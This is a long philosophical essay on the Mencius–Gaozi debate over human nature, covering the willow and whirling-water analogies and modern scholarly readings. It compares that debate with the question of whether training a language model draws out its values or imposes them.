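# The Mencius–Gaozi debate on human nature, and whether training an AI draws out its values or imposes them

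## Mencius, Gaozi and how language models are trained

The Mencius–Gaozi debate is a short series of exchanges about human nature from fourth-century BCE China. It survives in the *Mencius*, a book of the Confucian philosopher Mencius's conversations and sayings. Gaozi, an older thinker, held that people have to be made moral, much as willow wood has to be made into cups. Mencius answered that morality grows from tendencies people already have. Both men accepted that people can become good, but they disagreed about whether a successful teacher draws out the pupil's values or puts them in.

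Companies that build AI language models face a similar question. They first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, then train it again until it behaves like a helpful and honest assistant. The second round of training may bring out something the first left in the model, or it may impose something foreign. The comparison is only an analogy, since Mencius was talking about people, and a machine may not have anything that deserves to be called a "nature". So the Chinese arguments come first, in their own terms.

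### The two men and the book

"Mencius" is a Latin form that Jesuit missionaries coined in the seventeenth century for Mengzi, "Master Meng". His name was Meng Ke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* article gives his traditional dates, 372 to 289 BCE; Eno's annotated translation, *Mencius* (2016), estimates roughly 380 to 300. He came from Zou, a small state in what is now Shandong, and followed the teaching of Confucius, who had died about a century before his birth. According to an early biography, he was a pupil of Confucius's grandson, but most modern scholars doubt this.

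This was the Warring States period, when the Zhou kings reigned only in name and the rulers of the separate states fought each other for the whole of China. The rulers also competed for talent, and educated men travelled from court to court selling advice on war, farming and administration. Mencius, on Eno's reconstruction, taught quietly until he was about sixty, then began travelling in search of a king who would govern by benevolence instead of force. Around 314 BCE he won a high advisory post in Qi, one of the strong states. The king of Qi soon attacked the neighbouring state of Yan, after manoeuvring Mencius into seeming to approve. Mencius resigned and went home to teach.

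Mencius and his immediate disciples compiled the *Mencius*, which was perhaps finished shortly after his death. A commentator named Zhao Qi edited and shortened it in the second century CE, and his version is the one that survives. It has seven books, each divided into halves A and B, which are divided into numbered chapters. The label 6A1 therefore means the first chapter in the first half of book six in any translation.

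The debate opens book six. In 6A1 Gaozi compares human nature to willow wood, in 6A2 he compares it to whirling water that will run wherever someone digs a channel, and in 6A3 he and Mencius argue over what the word "nature" means. In 6A4 they argue over whether rightness comes from inside a person or from outside, and two other speakers continue that argument in 6A5. In 6A6 Mencius explains to his disciple Gongduzi what he means by calling human nature good.

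Nearly everything known about Gaozi comes from his opponent's side, in these chapters and one other passage of the same book, 2A2. Eno finds the book's portrait of Mencius believable, partly because it shows him as irritating, inconsistent and quick to excuse his own conduct, traits that loyal followers would hardly have invented. But the book could portray Mencius accurately and still be unfair to the people he argued with. Each of the first five chapters of 6A ends with a retort from Mencius or his disciple, and the reader never learns whether Gaozi had an answer. Eno suspects that the compilers included such passages to teach their own school how to win arguments about human nature.

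Modern scholars disagree about whether Mencius won the debate, and Chong (2007) reviews their verdicts in *Debating Human Nature*. The translator Arthur Waley dismissed the discussion as "a mass of irrelevant analogies". D. C. Lau, another translator, thought it unlikely that Mencius habitually argued pointlessly or that non sequiturs always silenced his opponents. Lau persuaded the historian A. C. Graham, who had shared Waley's opinion, but Chad Hansen still holds that Mencius argued in the way Lau thought unlikely. Chong thinks that Mencius fails to refute Gaozi in the first three chapters and that the real issue emerges only in 6A4 and 6A5.

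A little evidence about Gaozi survives outside the *Mencius*, so the Internet Encyclopedia article is slightly too strong in saying he is known only from that book. The Chinese Text Project's *Gong Meng*, a chapter from the book of the rival philosopher Mozi, ends with three brief exchanges about a man called Gaozi. In the first, Mozi's pupils report that Gaozi accuses Mozi of preaching righteousness while behaving badly, and they want Mozi to denounce him. Mozi declines, saying that blame from such a man is better than indifference. In the second, the pupils report that Gaozi practises benevolence zealously, and Mozi compares him to someone standing on tiptoe to look tall, who cannot keep it up for long. In the third, Gaozi says he can govern a state, and Mozi replies that he cannot even govern himself.

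If this is the same man, he must have been much older than Mencius, since Mozi was active in the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE. The identification is plausible, but the exchanges are weak evidence about his life because Mozi's followers wrote them down, and they too had reason to make Gaozi look foolish. The exchanges do suggest that people thought he cared about benevolence and made a show of practising it, which fits poorly with any picture of him as an enemy of morality. Scholars still disagree about his school. Some place him with the Confucians and others with Mozi's school, while later Confucians called him a Daoist, probably anachronistically.

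### Nature, benevolence and rightness

Mencius and Gaozi's quarrel centred on how much the word *xing*, "nature", covers. A thing's *xing* is what it is, or tends to become, by itself.

In the writing of the time, xing was hard to separate from *sheng*, "life" or "inborn". The two words sounded almost alike, and Graham showed that scribes probably wrote them with the same character. Gaozi relies on this connection in 6A3. In Eno's translation, he says that "nature" simply means "inborn"; in James Legge's older version, in the Chinese Text Project's *Gaozi I*, he says "Life is what we call nature!" In 6A4 he adds that the appetites for food and sex are nature. In this sense, a person's xing is what that person is born with, and none of it is moral as it stands.

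According to Graham, whose 1967 essay the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* article follows, people in Mencius's time understood a thing's nature as the characteristics it will develop in an environment healthy for its kind. Bearing fruit is part of an orange tree's nature, even though most orange seeds never germinate. Speech is part of human nature, even though a child who hears no language before adolescence may never acquire it. Mencius could call human nature good while living among people who behaved atrociously, because he meant that people tend to become good under decent conditions, starting from inborn beginnings that he called sprouts.

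If a "healthy" environment just means one that makes people good, Mencius's claim is true by definition and uninformative. The Stanford article acknowledges this problem but says Mencius had other support. He appealed to reactions that most people recognise in themselves, such as compassion for someone suffering, and to the observation that people show less compassion when they are hungry or deprived. Evidence can therefore count against the claim. However, someone still has to decide which conditions count as healthy, and Mencius's critics need not accept his choice.

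The two virtues that matter most in the debate are *ren* and *yi*. Ren, "benevolence" (Eno prefers "humanity"), is care for others, beginning with one's own family and extending less strongly to strangers and even animals. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the word means something close to virtue as a whole, but Mencius generally uses it in this narrower sense. Yi, translated as "righteousness" or "rightness", is doing what is fitting and disdaining what is shameful. A person with a full measure of yi sees that a large bribe is as shameful as a small one, and will not put up with contemptuous treatment. Together, as *ren yi*, the words are shorthand for morality in general, which Gaozi says must be made out of human nature.

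### Yang Zhu and the Mohists

Besides Gaozi, Mencius had Yang Zhu and Mozi in mind as opponents. He complained in 3B9 that their doctrines filled the world, and his own doctrine makes more sense as an answer to both.

Almost nothing is certain about Yang Zhu, whose views historians have pieced together from hostile reports and a few chapters in later anthologies. The Stanford article sets out his likely argument. Confucians and Mohists (the followers of Mozi) agreed that Heaven, the higher power behind the course of history, lays down the right way to live, and that this way can demand extreme self-sacrifice. Yang Zhu accepted the first point and used it against the second. If human beings have a nature, Heaven gave it to them, so living by it cannot go against Heaven's will. Nothing looks more natural than keeping oneself alive. A person who looks after his own survival is therefore doing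 what Heaven wants, and the sacrifices that moralists ask for pervert our nature.

The Mohists took the opposite approach. They were a disciplined community, part religious and part military, that sent experts in siege defence to help small states under attack. Their best-known teaching, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* article explains, was impartial concern: people should care about the welfare of others without distinguishing between themselves, their associates and strangers. Mozi admitted that people do not seem disposed to live this way, but he thought this hardly mattered, because rewards and punishments can change what people want. His evidence was King Ling of Chu, who liked slender waists. The king's subjects ate only one meal a day, until they needed canes to stand and walls to lean on as they walked, and the change took less than a generation. Mozi reasoned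 that if people will starve to please a ruler, they can surely learn to care for strangers.

The story proves less than Mozi wanted. It shows that a ruler can very quickly change what people do, but it doesn't show whether the people of Chu had come to love thinness for itself or would have gone back to two meals once the king was dead.

Mencius took something from each side. He agreed with Yang Zhu that human beings have a definite nature given by Heaven, but thought Yang Zhu had left out the half that includes compassion. Against the Mohists, he argued that this nature limits what moral teachers can reasonably ask of people. In 3A5 he asks whether the Mohist Yi Zhi really believes that a man feels the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his own nephew. Gaozi is harder to place. Yang Zhu would not have objected to his claim that food and sex are natural, but Gaozi's confidence that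 people can be shaped sounds more like Mozi.

In 6A6, Gongduzi lists for Mencius three views of human nature then in circulation. Gaozi says that nature is neither good nor bad. Some say that it can become either, and point out that the people loved goodness under good kings and violence under tyrants. Others say that some people are good by nature and others bad, which is how a wicked man could live under a sage ruler and a sage could have a wicked father. Gongduzi then asks whether all of these views are wrong.

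### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what is likely to come next. Developers train it in stages instead of writing its behaviour line by line, as they would for ordinary software.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. *The persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how it works. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of computer code or a conversation from an internet forum, and learns to predict what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the real text more probable next time. This repeats over a vast collection of documents. The result is a base model, which Anthropic likens to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete.

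A base model continues documents, and answering a question is only one way to do that. Given the sentence "Why does bread go stale?", it could reasonably continue with "Why does milk turn sour? Here are ten kitchen questions that readers sent us this month," as many web pages do. It could also reasonably continue with an answer if the sentence looked like the start of an encyclopedia entry. An assistant given the same sentence replies that the starch in the crumb slowly turns back into crystals, and perhaps suggests freezing the loaf.

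Developers can get rudimentary assistant replies from a base model without any more training. They lay out a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put the question in the user's part, and let the model write the assistant's reply. Post-training, the name for all the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant with a chosen character, refines these replies. Developers might train the model on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want, or have it produce many answers and reinforce the ones that score well. Either way, they encourage replies in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and discourage useless or harmful ones. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It covers both the original developer's post-training and a hospital's later training of the finished assistant on its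 own medical notes.

Post-training can be understood as elicitation or as imposition. On the first view, it draws out dispositions the base model already has, much as Mencius thought good teaching does with a child. On the second, it forces foreign constraints on the model, which is how Mencius interpreted Gaozi's analogy of carving cups from willow. The parallel is imperfect because a base model's dispositions, unlike those a child is born with, come from training on text that people wrote. A model's "nature" in this comparison can therefore only mean whatever it tends to do before anyone tries to give it a character.

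## The willow and the cups: does making people good damage them?

Chapter 6A1 contains one speech by each man. Gaozi speaks first. He says that human nature is like the willow and rightness is like cups and bowls, and that turning human nature into benevolence and rightness is like turning willow wood into cups. He doesn't say who does the making, what tools they use, or why he thinks the comparison holds. But willows don't grow cups, so someone who wants a cup has to cut and work the wood, and on Gaozi's view someone who wants benevolent and righteous people has to work on them in much the same way.

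Mencius answers by asking, in Eno's translation, whether Gaozi can make cups by following the willow's "natural grain" or only after he has "hacked" the wood. He then asks whether, if making cups means hacking the willow, making people humane and righteous means hacking people. Without waiting for a reply, he charges that Gaozi's teaching will be a disaster for humaneness and righteousness everywhere.

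Translators disagree about that last charge. The verb comes from the word for disaster, and Chong notes that it can mean either to bring disaster on something or to regard it as a disaster. Eno takes it in the first sense and has people "destroy" morality. Chan's *Philosophical Thought of Mencius* (2014) has them "consider humanity and righteousness as calamity". Chan's rendering makes better sense of the argument, because it explains how a theory could do harm. People who hear that becoming good means losing their nature will see goodness as a misfortune and avoid it.

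### The argument in steps

Mencius's questions add up to an argument, part of which he leaves unspoken:

1. Making people benevolent and righteous is like making cups out of willow. (This is Gaozi's comparison.)
2. Nobody can make cups by going along with the willow's nature. The maker has to do violence to it.
3. So making people benevolent and righteous does violence to human nature.
4. People who believe this will see morality as a misfortune and keep away from it.
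5. Nobody should teach a doctrine that has this effect. (Mencius takes this for granted.)
6. So Gaozi should give up his doctrine.

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument by analogy. Jones (2016), in *Correlative Reasoning about Water in Mengzi 6A2*, gives the standard form, in which one object has some feature, a second object resembles the first, and so the second has the feature too. Such an argument is strong only if the resemblance is relevant to that feature. Mencius doesn't believe in this resemblance, and Jones lists the willow among Mencius's negative analogies, in which he denies that two things are alike. Mencius borrows the comparison from Gaozi to show where it leads, and he relies on Gaozi finding step 3 intolerable.

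The wording of step 3 is slightly charitable to Mencius, who asks about violence to people, although the comparison concerned their nature. Chong does not object to this, since Mencius had just asked about the nature of the willow and probably meant people's nature too.

The later steps concern the effects of teaching the doctrine. A doctrine can have bad effects and still be true, so by modern standards these steps give Gaozi a reason not to teach his doctrine but don't show that it is false. Early Chinese readers may have given them more weight. Donald Munro, in a comment that Chong prints, points out that Chinese thinkers of many schools accepted or rejected a doctrine according to how it would make its hearers behave. By that standard, it is a serious objection to Gaozi's doctrine that telling people morality is unnatural takes away their incentive to do right.

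Scholars also disagree about how much Mencius is attacking. Eno thinks the first three exchanges test Gaozi's metaphors, with Mencius looking for the weak point in each, and are not really about human nature. Law (2024), in *Mengziʼs Reception of Two All-Out Externality Statements on Yì 義*, thinks Mencius is attacking the point Gaozi uses the image to make, not his choice of image. On Law's reconstruction, Mencius takes Gaozi to mean that benevolence and rightness fit nothing in human nature, just as being a cup fits nothing in a willow's nature, and therefore that people have no disposition toward either virtue. The closing charge favours Law, since Mencius would hardly call a poorly chosen image a calamity for the whole world.

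### Timber and tree

Chong here follows Kwong-loi Shun's study of Mencius. Shun noticed that Gaozi compares human nature to the willow, while Mencius compares it to the *nature* of the willow.

For Gaozi, the willow is a material, and its important feature is pliability. A craftsman can bend or cut it into different shapes, and human nature can likewise go in a good or a bad direction depending on who shapes it. Nothing in this picture corresponds to the willow's own nature. The counterpart would have to be "the nature of human nature", an odd phrase that could only mean the way human nature responds to shaping, that is, its pliability.

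For Mencius, the willow is a living plant whose nature is to grow into a full-sized tree. In his version of the analogy, the willow corresponds to the person, and its tendency to grow corresponds to human nature. This makes step 2 plainly true, because willows don't naturally become bowls, and making a bowl means stopping the tree from growing. But step 1 is no longer quite what Gaozi said.

Eno's phrase "natural grain" reads well but hides this. Timber has grain as much as a living tree does, and a good carver follows it. If Mencius were asking about grain, Gaozi could answer that of course a craftsman can make cups by following it, and that only bad craftsmen don't. The Chinese word is *xing*, which both men also use for human nature, and the force of Mencius's question depends on what he thinks the word means.

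The change isn't necessarily a trick. Mencius took a thing's nature to be its healthy growth, so it was obvious to him to ask what a willow would become if nobody cut it down. Gaozi meant by "nature" only what a thing has at birth. They don't argue about the definition until 6A3, and in 6A1 each takes the other's words in his own sense of "nature."

Law's reconstruction needs some care for the same reason. A willow has no tendency to become a cup, but its properties make it suitable for cups, which is why people make them from willow and not from sand. The phrase "fits nothing in its nature" doesn't distinguish tendency from suitability. Gaozi's comparison commits him to saying that human nature doesn't develop toward benevolence by itself, but he can still say that it takes benevolence well. Literacy is a modern example of something that doesn't develop by itself but suits human nature.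 No child starts reading spontaneously in a place without writing, but nearly every child can learn, and few adults think of having learned as an injury. Law is careful to say that the subject is what Mencius took Gaozi to mean, which the *Mencius* shows more reliably than what Gaozi did mean. Mencius may well have understood Gaozi to be making the stronger claim, that benevolence fits nothing in human nature.

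### What Gaozi can say in reply

Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher who wrote one of the main commentaries on the *Mencius*, thought Gaozi's view resembled that of Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE who called human nature bad. On Zhu Xi's reading, Gaozi holds that human nature contains no benevolence or rightness until somebody works on it. Xunzi did use a similar image, comparing the sage who produces ritual and rightness to a potter moulding clay.

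Chong rejects the comparison for two reasons. First, calling morality a construction implies nothing good or bad about what it was constructed from, just as a carpenter who makes a bowl need not think there was anything wrong with the log. Second, Xunzi may not have been describing an original state when he called nature bad. On the reading Chong accepts, badness results when people leave their desires unregulated while competing for limited goods. Wong (2025), in *Human Nature in the Ethics of Mengzi and Xunzi*, also finds the two Confucians closer than their slogans suggest, since Xunzi admits that some inborn dispositions help motivate moral cultivation and Mencius admits that some can get in its way. So even if Gaozi had agreed with Xunzi, he would not have had to think that people start out wicked.

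Once Zhu Xi's reading is set aside, Gaozi has a reasonable defence against step 3. Chong's version depends on distinguishing violence from violation. Eno's translation has Mencius talk of hacking the willow, while Chan's has him talk of violating its nature. Gaozi can admit to hacking, since the word only describes how the wood is cut, but "violating" implies that the wood had a claim to be left as it was. Chong argues that the force needed depends on how pliable the material is, and that force applied to pliable material need not violate anything.

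Gaozi could also accept everything up to step 3 and dispute what follows. 6A1 doesn't record him praising benevolence and rightness, so he may not mind if people come to think badly of them. Or he may mind but deny that his theory will have that effect, which seems likelier if he is the same Gaozi whom Mozi's pupils described as practising benevolence zealously. On Chong's reading, Gaozi has offered an analogy and Mencius has interpreted it, but the two have not yet had an argument, and we can't tell whether Gaozi accepted the interpretation.

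One answer on Mencius's behalf is that a craftsman who wants cups has to kill the tree first, however pliable its wood is. Paul Goldin, a historian of early Chinese thought, makes a version of this point. Chong reasonably wonders in a note what the willow was like, since a cup-maker who needed only branches might have left the tree alive, and willows grow back well after cutting. But it matters more whether anything in a person corresponds to the living tree. A child who learns to be considerate may no longer become what they would otherwise have become, but that is a loss only if they were growing toward something better. Mencius thinks they were, but he gives no reason for it in 6A1, and the image of the dead tree doesn't supply one.

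The other answer is that something pliant can still be hurt. A pliant person may suffer terribly, perhaps even more than others, because they put up less resistance. This is true, but it counts against cruel teachers rather than Gaozi's account of where virtue comes from. He never claimed that every way of shaping people was harmless, and a gentle teacher could accept his account.

Mencius also believed in shaping people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his warning in 3A4 that people with full stomachs and warm clothes who receive no instruction come close to being animals, and his instruction included ritual and the duties of each family and political role. In 4A1, which Chan quotes, he says that even the sharpest eyes and most skilful hands cannot draw squares and circles without a carpenter's set square and compasses. Chan explains that the sages of the past serve the same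 purpose in moral training. Both Mencius and Gaozi therefore want teachers, models and effort. They disagree about whether this work develops an inclination the pupil already has.

### Lau's two arguments for Mencius

In *On Mencius' Use of the Method of Analogy in Argument*, Lau (1963) tries hardest to find a real refutation here. Chong sets out two of Lau's arguments and answers both.

One of them tries to show that Gaozi contradicts himself. Lau argues that saying it does violence to people's nature to make them moral amounts to calling it bad because it is artificial and unnatural. But "bad" is a moral judgment, so Gaozi makes moral judgments even while he explains morality away. If he can't avoid making them, they can't be artificial and unnatural.

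Chong replies that Gaozi has made no such judgment. Gaozi said how benevolence and rightness come about, and the complaint about violence came from Mencius. Gaozi surely made moral judgments in daily life, but his claim here is of a different kind. Philosophers call a claim made within morality, such as "you ought to repay him", first-order, and a claim about what morality is or where it comes from second-order. "Benevolence and rightness come from working on human nature" is second-order. It is equally compatible with wanting people to be benevolent and with not caring whether they are.

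Lau's inference has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the two levels. Even if people can't avoid doing something, the form in which they do it may not be inborn. Hardly any adult can avoid thinking in some particular language, for example, but everyone learned that language from other people. Gaozi could say that adults can't help judging others morally because they were thoroughly shaped to do so.

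The remaining argument is that Gaozi's words might be disastrous even if they are harmless in themselves. Strictly, his position implies that making people immoral would violate their nature just as much as making them moral. But someone hostile to morality could easily leave out the first half and argue that since being moral is unnatural, being immoral must be natural. Lau accepts that this would misrepresent Gaozi, and doesn't accuse Gaozi himself of being hostile to morality.

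Chong regards this as a first-order restatement of Mencius's moral anxiety. He is right about the logic. The hostile person's inference is bad, for the same reason that uncut willow is not a broken cup, and a theory isn't false because people draw bad inferences from it. But Lau's argument is a very plausible account of what worried Mencius. Mencius lived among teachers competing for rulers' attention, and a slogan that could excuse cruelty or selfishness was dangerous whatever its author meant by it. His charge at the end of 6A1 is about the effect Gaozi's *words* will have, and Lau has shown one way they might have it.

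Chong himself eventually concludes that the two levels can't be kept apart in Mencius's full picture of the moral mind, because on that picture people can keep up benevolence and rightness only if they believe these arise from their deeper selves. If so, a theory of where morality comes from does affect whether people go on being moral. But that is a claim about human psychology, and 6A1 contains no evidence for it. Plenty of people have held on to commitments that they knew their parents or their religion had instilled in them.

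### The exchange by Mohist rules

Modern logic may be the wrong standard for a debate from the fourth century BCE. Mozi's later followers worked out China's first systematic account of reasoning, which dealt mostly with analogy. Chan uses it to assess the debate, assuming that thinkers outside Mozi's school argued in similar ways before anyone wrote the rules down. These followers distinguished four kinds of argument and warned of a typical mistake in each.

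| Kind of argument | What the speaker does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplification | Brings up another thing to throw light on this one | Two things alike in some respects may differ in others |
| Parallel | Sets two statements side by side to show that both hold | The match holds only up to a point |
| Imitation | Asks why he may not do what his opponent does | Similar claims may rest on different grounds |
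| Extension | Ties something the opponent rejects to something he accepts | The opponent may have used different criteria in the two cases |

Chan classifies Gaozi's opening sentence as an exemplification, since human nature and the willow are both given by nature, and rightness and a cup are both products of human work. Chan calls Gaozi's sentence about making people moral as cups are made from willow a parallel, and Mencius's reply an extension. Because Gaozi accepts the parallel, he must also accept that everyone in the world, himself included, would regard morality as a calamity. Chan concludes that Mencius "succeeds in overriding" the willow comparison and that Gaozi stretched a partial likeness too far.

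The first of Chan's two grounds for this verdict is that making cups requires violence to the willow, whereas being moral requires no violence to human nature. But whether being moral requires such violence is the point in dispute. Gaozi thinks the work is much the same in both cases, and Mencius has so far only asked him a pointed question about it. Chan also has Gaozi say that turning willow into cups goes against the willow's nature, but Gaozi says nothing of the kind in 6A1. Mencius introduces the idea in his question, and if Gaozi never held it, the comparison is less overstretched than Chan makes it look.

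The other ground is that Gaozi's claim would undermine the authority of morality. Gaozi might dislike this consequence, but by the Mohists' own standard that is not enough. Chan explains that an extension works when it uncovers an inconsistency in the opponent's position. Gaozi would be inconsistent only if he held that morality violates human nature, that it is no misfortune for those who acquire it, and that a violation is always a misfortune. The chapter doesn't show him holding any of these. The Mohist warning about criteria applies too. Gaozi may be happy to hack a willow because a willow doesn't mind, and unwilling to hack people because they do, while still viewing both as material for something better.

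So Mencius has shown that the doctrine has a drawback, but he has not refuted it. The drawback is real for anyone who thinks, as Gaozi apparently did, that people become good only through teaching, because teachers need willing pupils, and few would agree to be treated like the willow. This gives Gaozi a good reason to look for a better image. He doesn't defend the cups or answer the charge of violence, at least in the record that Mencius's side kept. In 6A2 he drops the willow and compares human nature to whirling water, which can run through any channel unharmed. Chong suggests that objections like the one about the dead tree may have led him to change the image.

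## The whirling water: does human nature lean toward good?

In 6A2 Gaozi compares human nature to water whirling in a pool, which runs east if someone opens a way out to the east and west if someone opens one to the west. He says human nature does not distinguish between good and bad, just as water does not distinguish between east and west. According to Stanford University's *Mèngzĭ 孟子 Mencius*, a word list for readers of the Chinese text, his verb for opening a way out can mean raising a sluice or breaking a dike. He is therefore probably thinking of irrigation or flood control.

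Water lets Gaozi keep his main claim without inviting the charge of violence, since water that has run east is still water and can be redirected west. Chong adds that water is even more pliable than willow and will flow in any direction. But the change of image also helps Mencius, as Denecke (2010) notes in *Interiority, Human Nature, and Exegesis in Mencius*. Wood is separate from the shape a craftsman gives it, whereas water's own weight affects where it flows.

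Mencius agrees that water will flow east or west, but asks whether it will flow up as readily as down. All people tend toward good, he says, as all water tends to run downward. Someone who slaps water can make it leap over his forehead, and someone who dams and leads it can keep it on a hill, but neither is the water's nature. When people become bad, their nature has been forced in a similar way. In 6A1 Mencius objected that Gaozi's theory made moral teaching a kind of violence. In 6A2 he treats corruption as the result of force instead.

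Mencius's Chinese literally means that no person is not good, just as no water fails to go down. James Legge's translation, as given by the Chinese Text Project, adds the word "tendency", and Denecke's adds "potential". They are right to add something, since Mencius knew plenty of bad people and immediately goes on to explain how people become bad.

The other detail is the word *shi*, which refers to whatever puts the water on the hill. Legge translates it as "the force applied". Denecke has "circumstances", as does *Mencio*, a Spanish translation that follows Arthur Waley on this point. "Force" suggests that somebody is pushing, while "circumstances" could include a famine or bad company, which corrupt people without anyone intending it. The wider sense fits better with 1A7, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mencius expects most people to turn to crime when they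 are hungry and afraid.

### Equal or unequal effort

Jones puts the disagreement in terms of effort. Gaozi and Mencius both accept that scholars can move people toward or away from goodness by changing their surroundings, much as engineers can move water. Gaozi thinks the two jobs are equally hard. Mencius thinks a good teacher only has to remove obstacles, as someone might clear fallen trees from a stream, while a corrupter has to remove obstacles and also turn people away from where they were already heading.

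On this account, we find out whether a nature leans by pushing it equally hard in opposite directions and comparing the results. Observing that people can go either way isn't enough, because Mencius himself says they can. Counting the good and bad people in a country won't settle the matter either, because dams can hold a great deal of water above its natural level, and Jones points out that neglect or a corrupt culture can stunt a real inclination.

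If *shi* means circumstances, the comparison is harder to make. A bad harvest can lead a village to steal without anyone's effort, so a crude measure of effort would imply that theft comes easily to human nature. Mencius would reply that hunger is itself a kind of pressure, but then we again have to decide which conditions are healthy.

### Does Mencius win the exchange?

Chad Hansen thinks that Mencius already knew what was right by intuition and regarded argument as wordplay that less cultivated people forced on him, so any reply that embarrassed the opponent would do. 6A2 fits this view poorly, because Mencius's question about up and down is relevant. It identifies a respect in which Gaozi's own water is not indifferent. The reply's reliance on an analogy is not a fault either. Chan observes that Chinese philosophers argued mainly by analogy, and a reader who rejected analogies on principle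 would have to reject Gaozi's too.

Gaozi seems to reason that whirling water has no preference for east over west, that human nature is like whirling water, and that human nature therefore has no preference for good over bad. Jones reads this in two ways. Gaozi may mean that whirling water has no tendency in any direction. Mencius has then shown that this premise is false, since water tends to run downward. Or Gaozi may mean only that it has no tendency to east or west, which is true. But then he needs a reason to think that good and bad are like east and west rather than up and down, and he gives none. On either reading, the image doesn't prove that human nature is neutral.

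Two modern scholars, Sarah Allan and Edward Slingerland, think Mencius wins this exchange. Slingerland says Mencius noticed a feature of water that Gaozi had missed. Allan adds that people can channel water only because it tends to flow downward. She is right. A ditch dug toward the east will empty the pool only if it slopes down from the pool, so Gaozi's example depends on the tendency he leaves out.

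Allan then goes further and says that because Mencius truly understood water, he knew that human nature tends toward the good. Chong objects that there is "no logical connection whatsoever" between this tendency and water's. In Chong's reading, Mencius uses the water to stress his strong belief that human nature must be good, as water must ordinarily run downward, but doesn't argue for it. Jones agrees, and points out that although birds and humans both walk on two legs, we can't infer that humans can fly because birds can.

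Some interpreters avoid the difficulty by treating the water as an illustration. Jones resists this at first, because he thinks 6A2 is the only place where Mencius explicitly says that people lean toward good. He takes 6A6 to say only that they can become good, which would also be true of people who leaned equally toward good and bad. He concludes that if the water is just an illustration, the book contains no argument that people lean toward good.

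That is probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia endorses Kwong-loi Shun's view that Mencius credits people with inborn emotional predispositions that already point toward goodness. If so, those emotions are the evidence for the leaning. Jones reaches a similar view, agreeing with D. C. Lau that the water gives Mencius an argument against Gaozi but only illustrates Mencius's own position.

### Does water really run downward?

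Even Mencius's success against Gaozi requires water to tend downward, and Jones doubts that it does. Water, he says, follows the path of least resistance, from high pressure to low. It rises in artesian wells, evaporates and climbs a dry wick. Mencius must also have known about floods. On the Min River, fast meltwater from the mountains rose over the banks where it met slow, silted stretches on the plain, until the official Li Bing built works to control it around 251 BCE. That was after Mencius's death, but similar rivers had flooded farmland throughout his life.

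Allan and Slingerland appeal to 6B11, where Mencius praises Yu, the legendary king who drained a great flood. They read this as praise for using water's tendency to flow down. Jones answers that Yu moved water where it met no resistance, which is different from using a downward tendency.

These examples weaken Mencius's argument less than Jones supposes. Water in an artesian well entered the rock on higher ground, and pressure from the water above pushes it up, so it has still descended overall. A river that climbs its bank is also on its way down from the mountains. Evaporation takes heat, which Mencius could count among the circumstances acting on the water. A wick does draw water up without help, but only a short way, and nobody in the fourth century BCE would have given up a rule about rivers because of it.

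Jones defends the premise differently. Thinkers of the third and second centuries BCE sorted things into two complementary groups, *yin* and *yang*, and supposed that members of a group shared its tendencies. Heaven, day, above and man were yang, while earth, night, below and woman were yin. Historians call this correlative reasoning. In an example Jones takes from the *Huainanzi*, a book of the second century BCE, startled birds fly up and startled fish dive because fire goes up and water goes down.

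This reasoning supports the claim in 6A2 that water naturally flows down. Water is associated with darkness, which is yin. The earth is also yin, so water naturally moves toward it, and because the earth is the opposite of heaven, that means moving down. Anyone who accepted these pairings had good reason to agree with Mencius about water, even though water can rise in wells and floods.

There are two historical objections, and Jones accepts the facts behind both. First, Graham held that no philosopher from Confucius to Han Fei, in the third century BCE, reasoned this way, and one of the earliest works that clearly does dates from 239 BCE, at least fifty years after Mencius died. Second, down to the fourth century BCE yin and yang meant only shade and sunshine, as on the two sides of a hill, and had no connection with water.

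Jones replies that Mencius need not have reasoned like this himself. Jones claims only that Mencius's answer to Gaozi is strong by the standards of people who held the cosmology, even if they lived a century or two later. He sees no principled reason to judge an argument only by the standards of its own time or of ours. He finds a partial precedent in Dong Zhongshu, a Han dynasty Confucian, who said that Mencius called human nature good because he compared it with the birds and beasts below, while Dong compared it with the sages above and would not call it good.

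This defence is consistent but achieves little, because almost any argument is strong by the standards of some group that accepts its premises, and Dong says nothing about water. Mencius doesn't need the defence anyway. In the Chinese Text Project's *Book 4*, which contains the Mohist chapters on universal love, Mozi says that with the right encouragement people would take to loving one another as fire goes up and water goes down. Mozi opposed the Confucians and had no theory of water to defend. He used the comparison because he expected his hearers to accept it, and Gaozi very likely accepted it too.

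### Why should "down" mean good?

Mencius also needs a reason to match goodness with low ground. Jones finds nothing in yin-yang cosmology that connects the two, and an opponent could just as easily match goodness with high ground. The image would then support the opposite doctrine, that people sink into bad conduct as water flows downhill, and only steady pressure from teachers and laws stops them. Waley complained that most of the analogies in book six could equally well disprove what Mencius wanted them to prove. He was writing about the argument over whether rightness is internal, but his complaint also applies to the water analogy.

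Gaozi could also have given a reply that the chapter doesn't record. In 6A4 he says that the appetites for food and sex are nature. Appetite acts on people much as weight acts on water, so he could say that people always run toward food, sex and comfort, and that whether they get them decently or by robbery depends on who has dug the channels. Human nature would then have a strong leaning and still be neutral between good and bad, just as the pool can drain through an eastern ditch or a western one when both slope downward. Mencius's question about up and down doesn't answer this argument. He would have to show that people have inclinations besides appetite and that these favour goodness, which no fact about water can establish.

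### The thin courtiers of Chu

The Mohists cited what they took to be historical evidence that people go where their rulers lead them. In one version of their King Ling story, all of Chu starves itself thin within a generation. Another version takes only a year and concerns just the king's ministers and officers. They breathe out before fastening their belts and have to lean on the wall to stand up, and by the end of the year the faces at court have turned dark.

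Mozi gives two more rulers as examples. Lord Wen of Jin liked rough clothing, so his officers came to court in sheepskin. Goujian of Yue, who admired courage, trained his soldiers for three years, then set fire to a boat and beat the drum for them to advance, and more than a hundred died. Mozi thinks caring for one another is easy and beneficial by comparison, and that people fail to do it only because no ruler rewards it.

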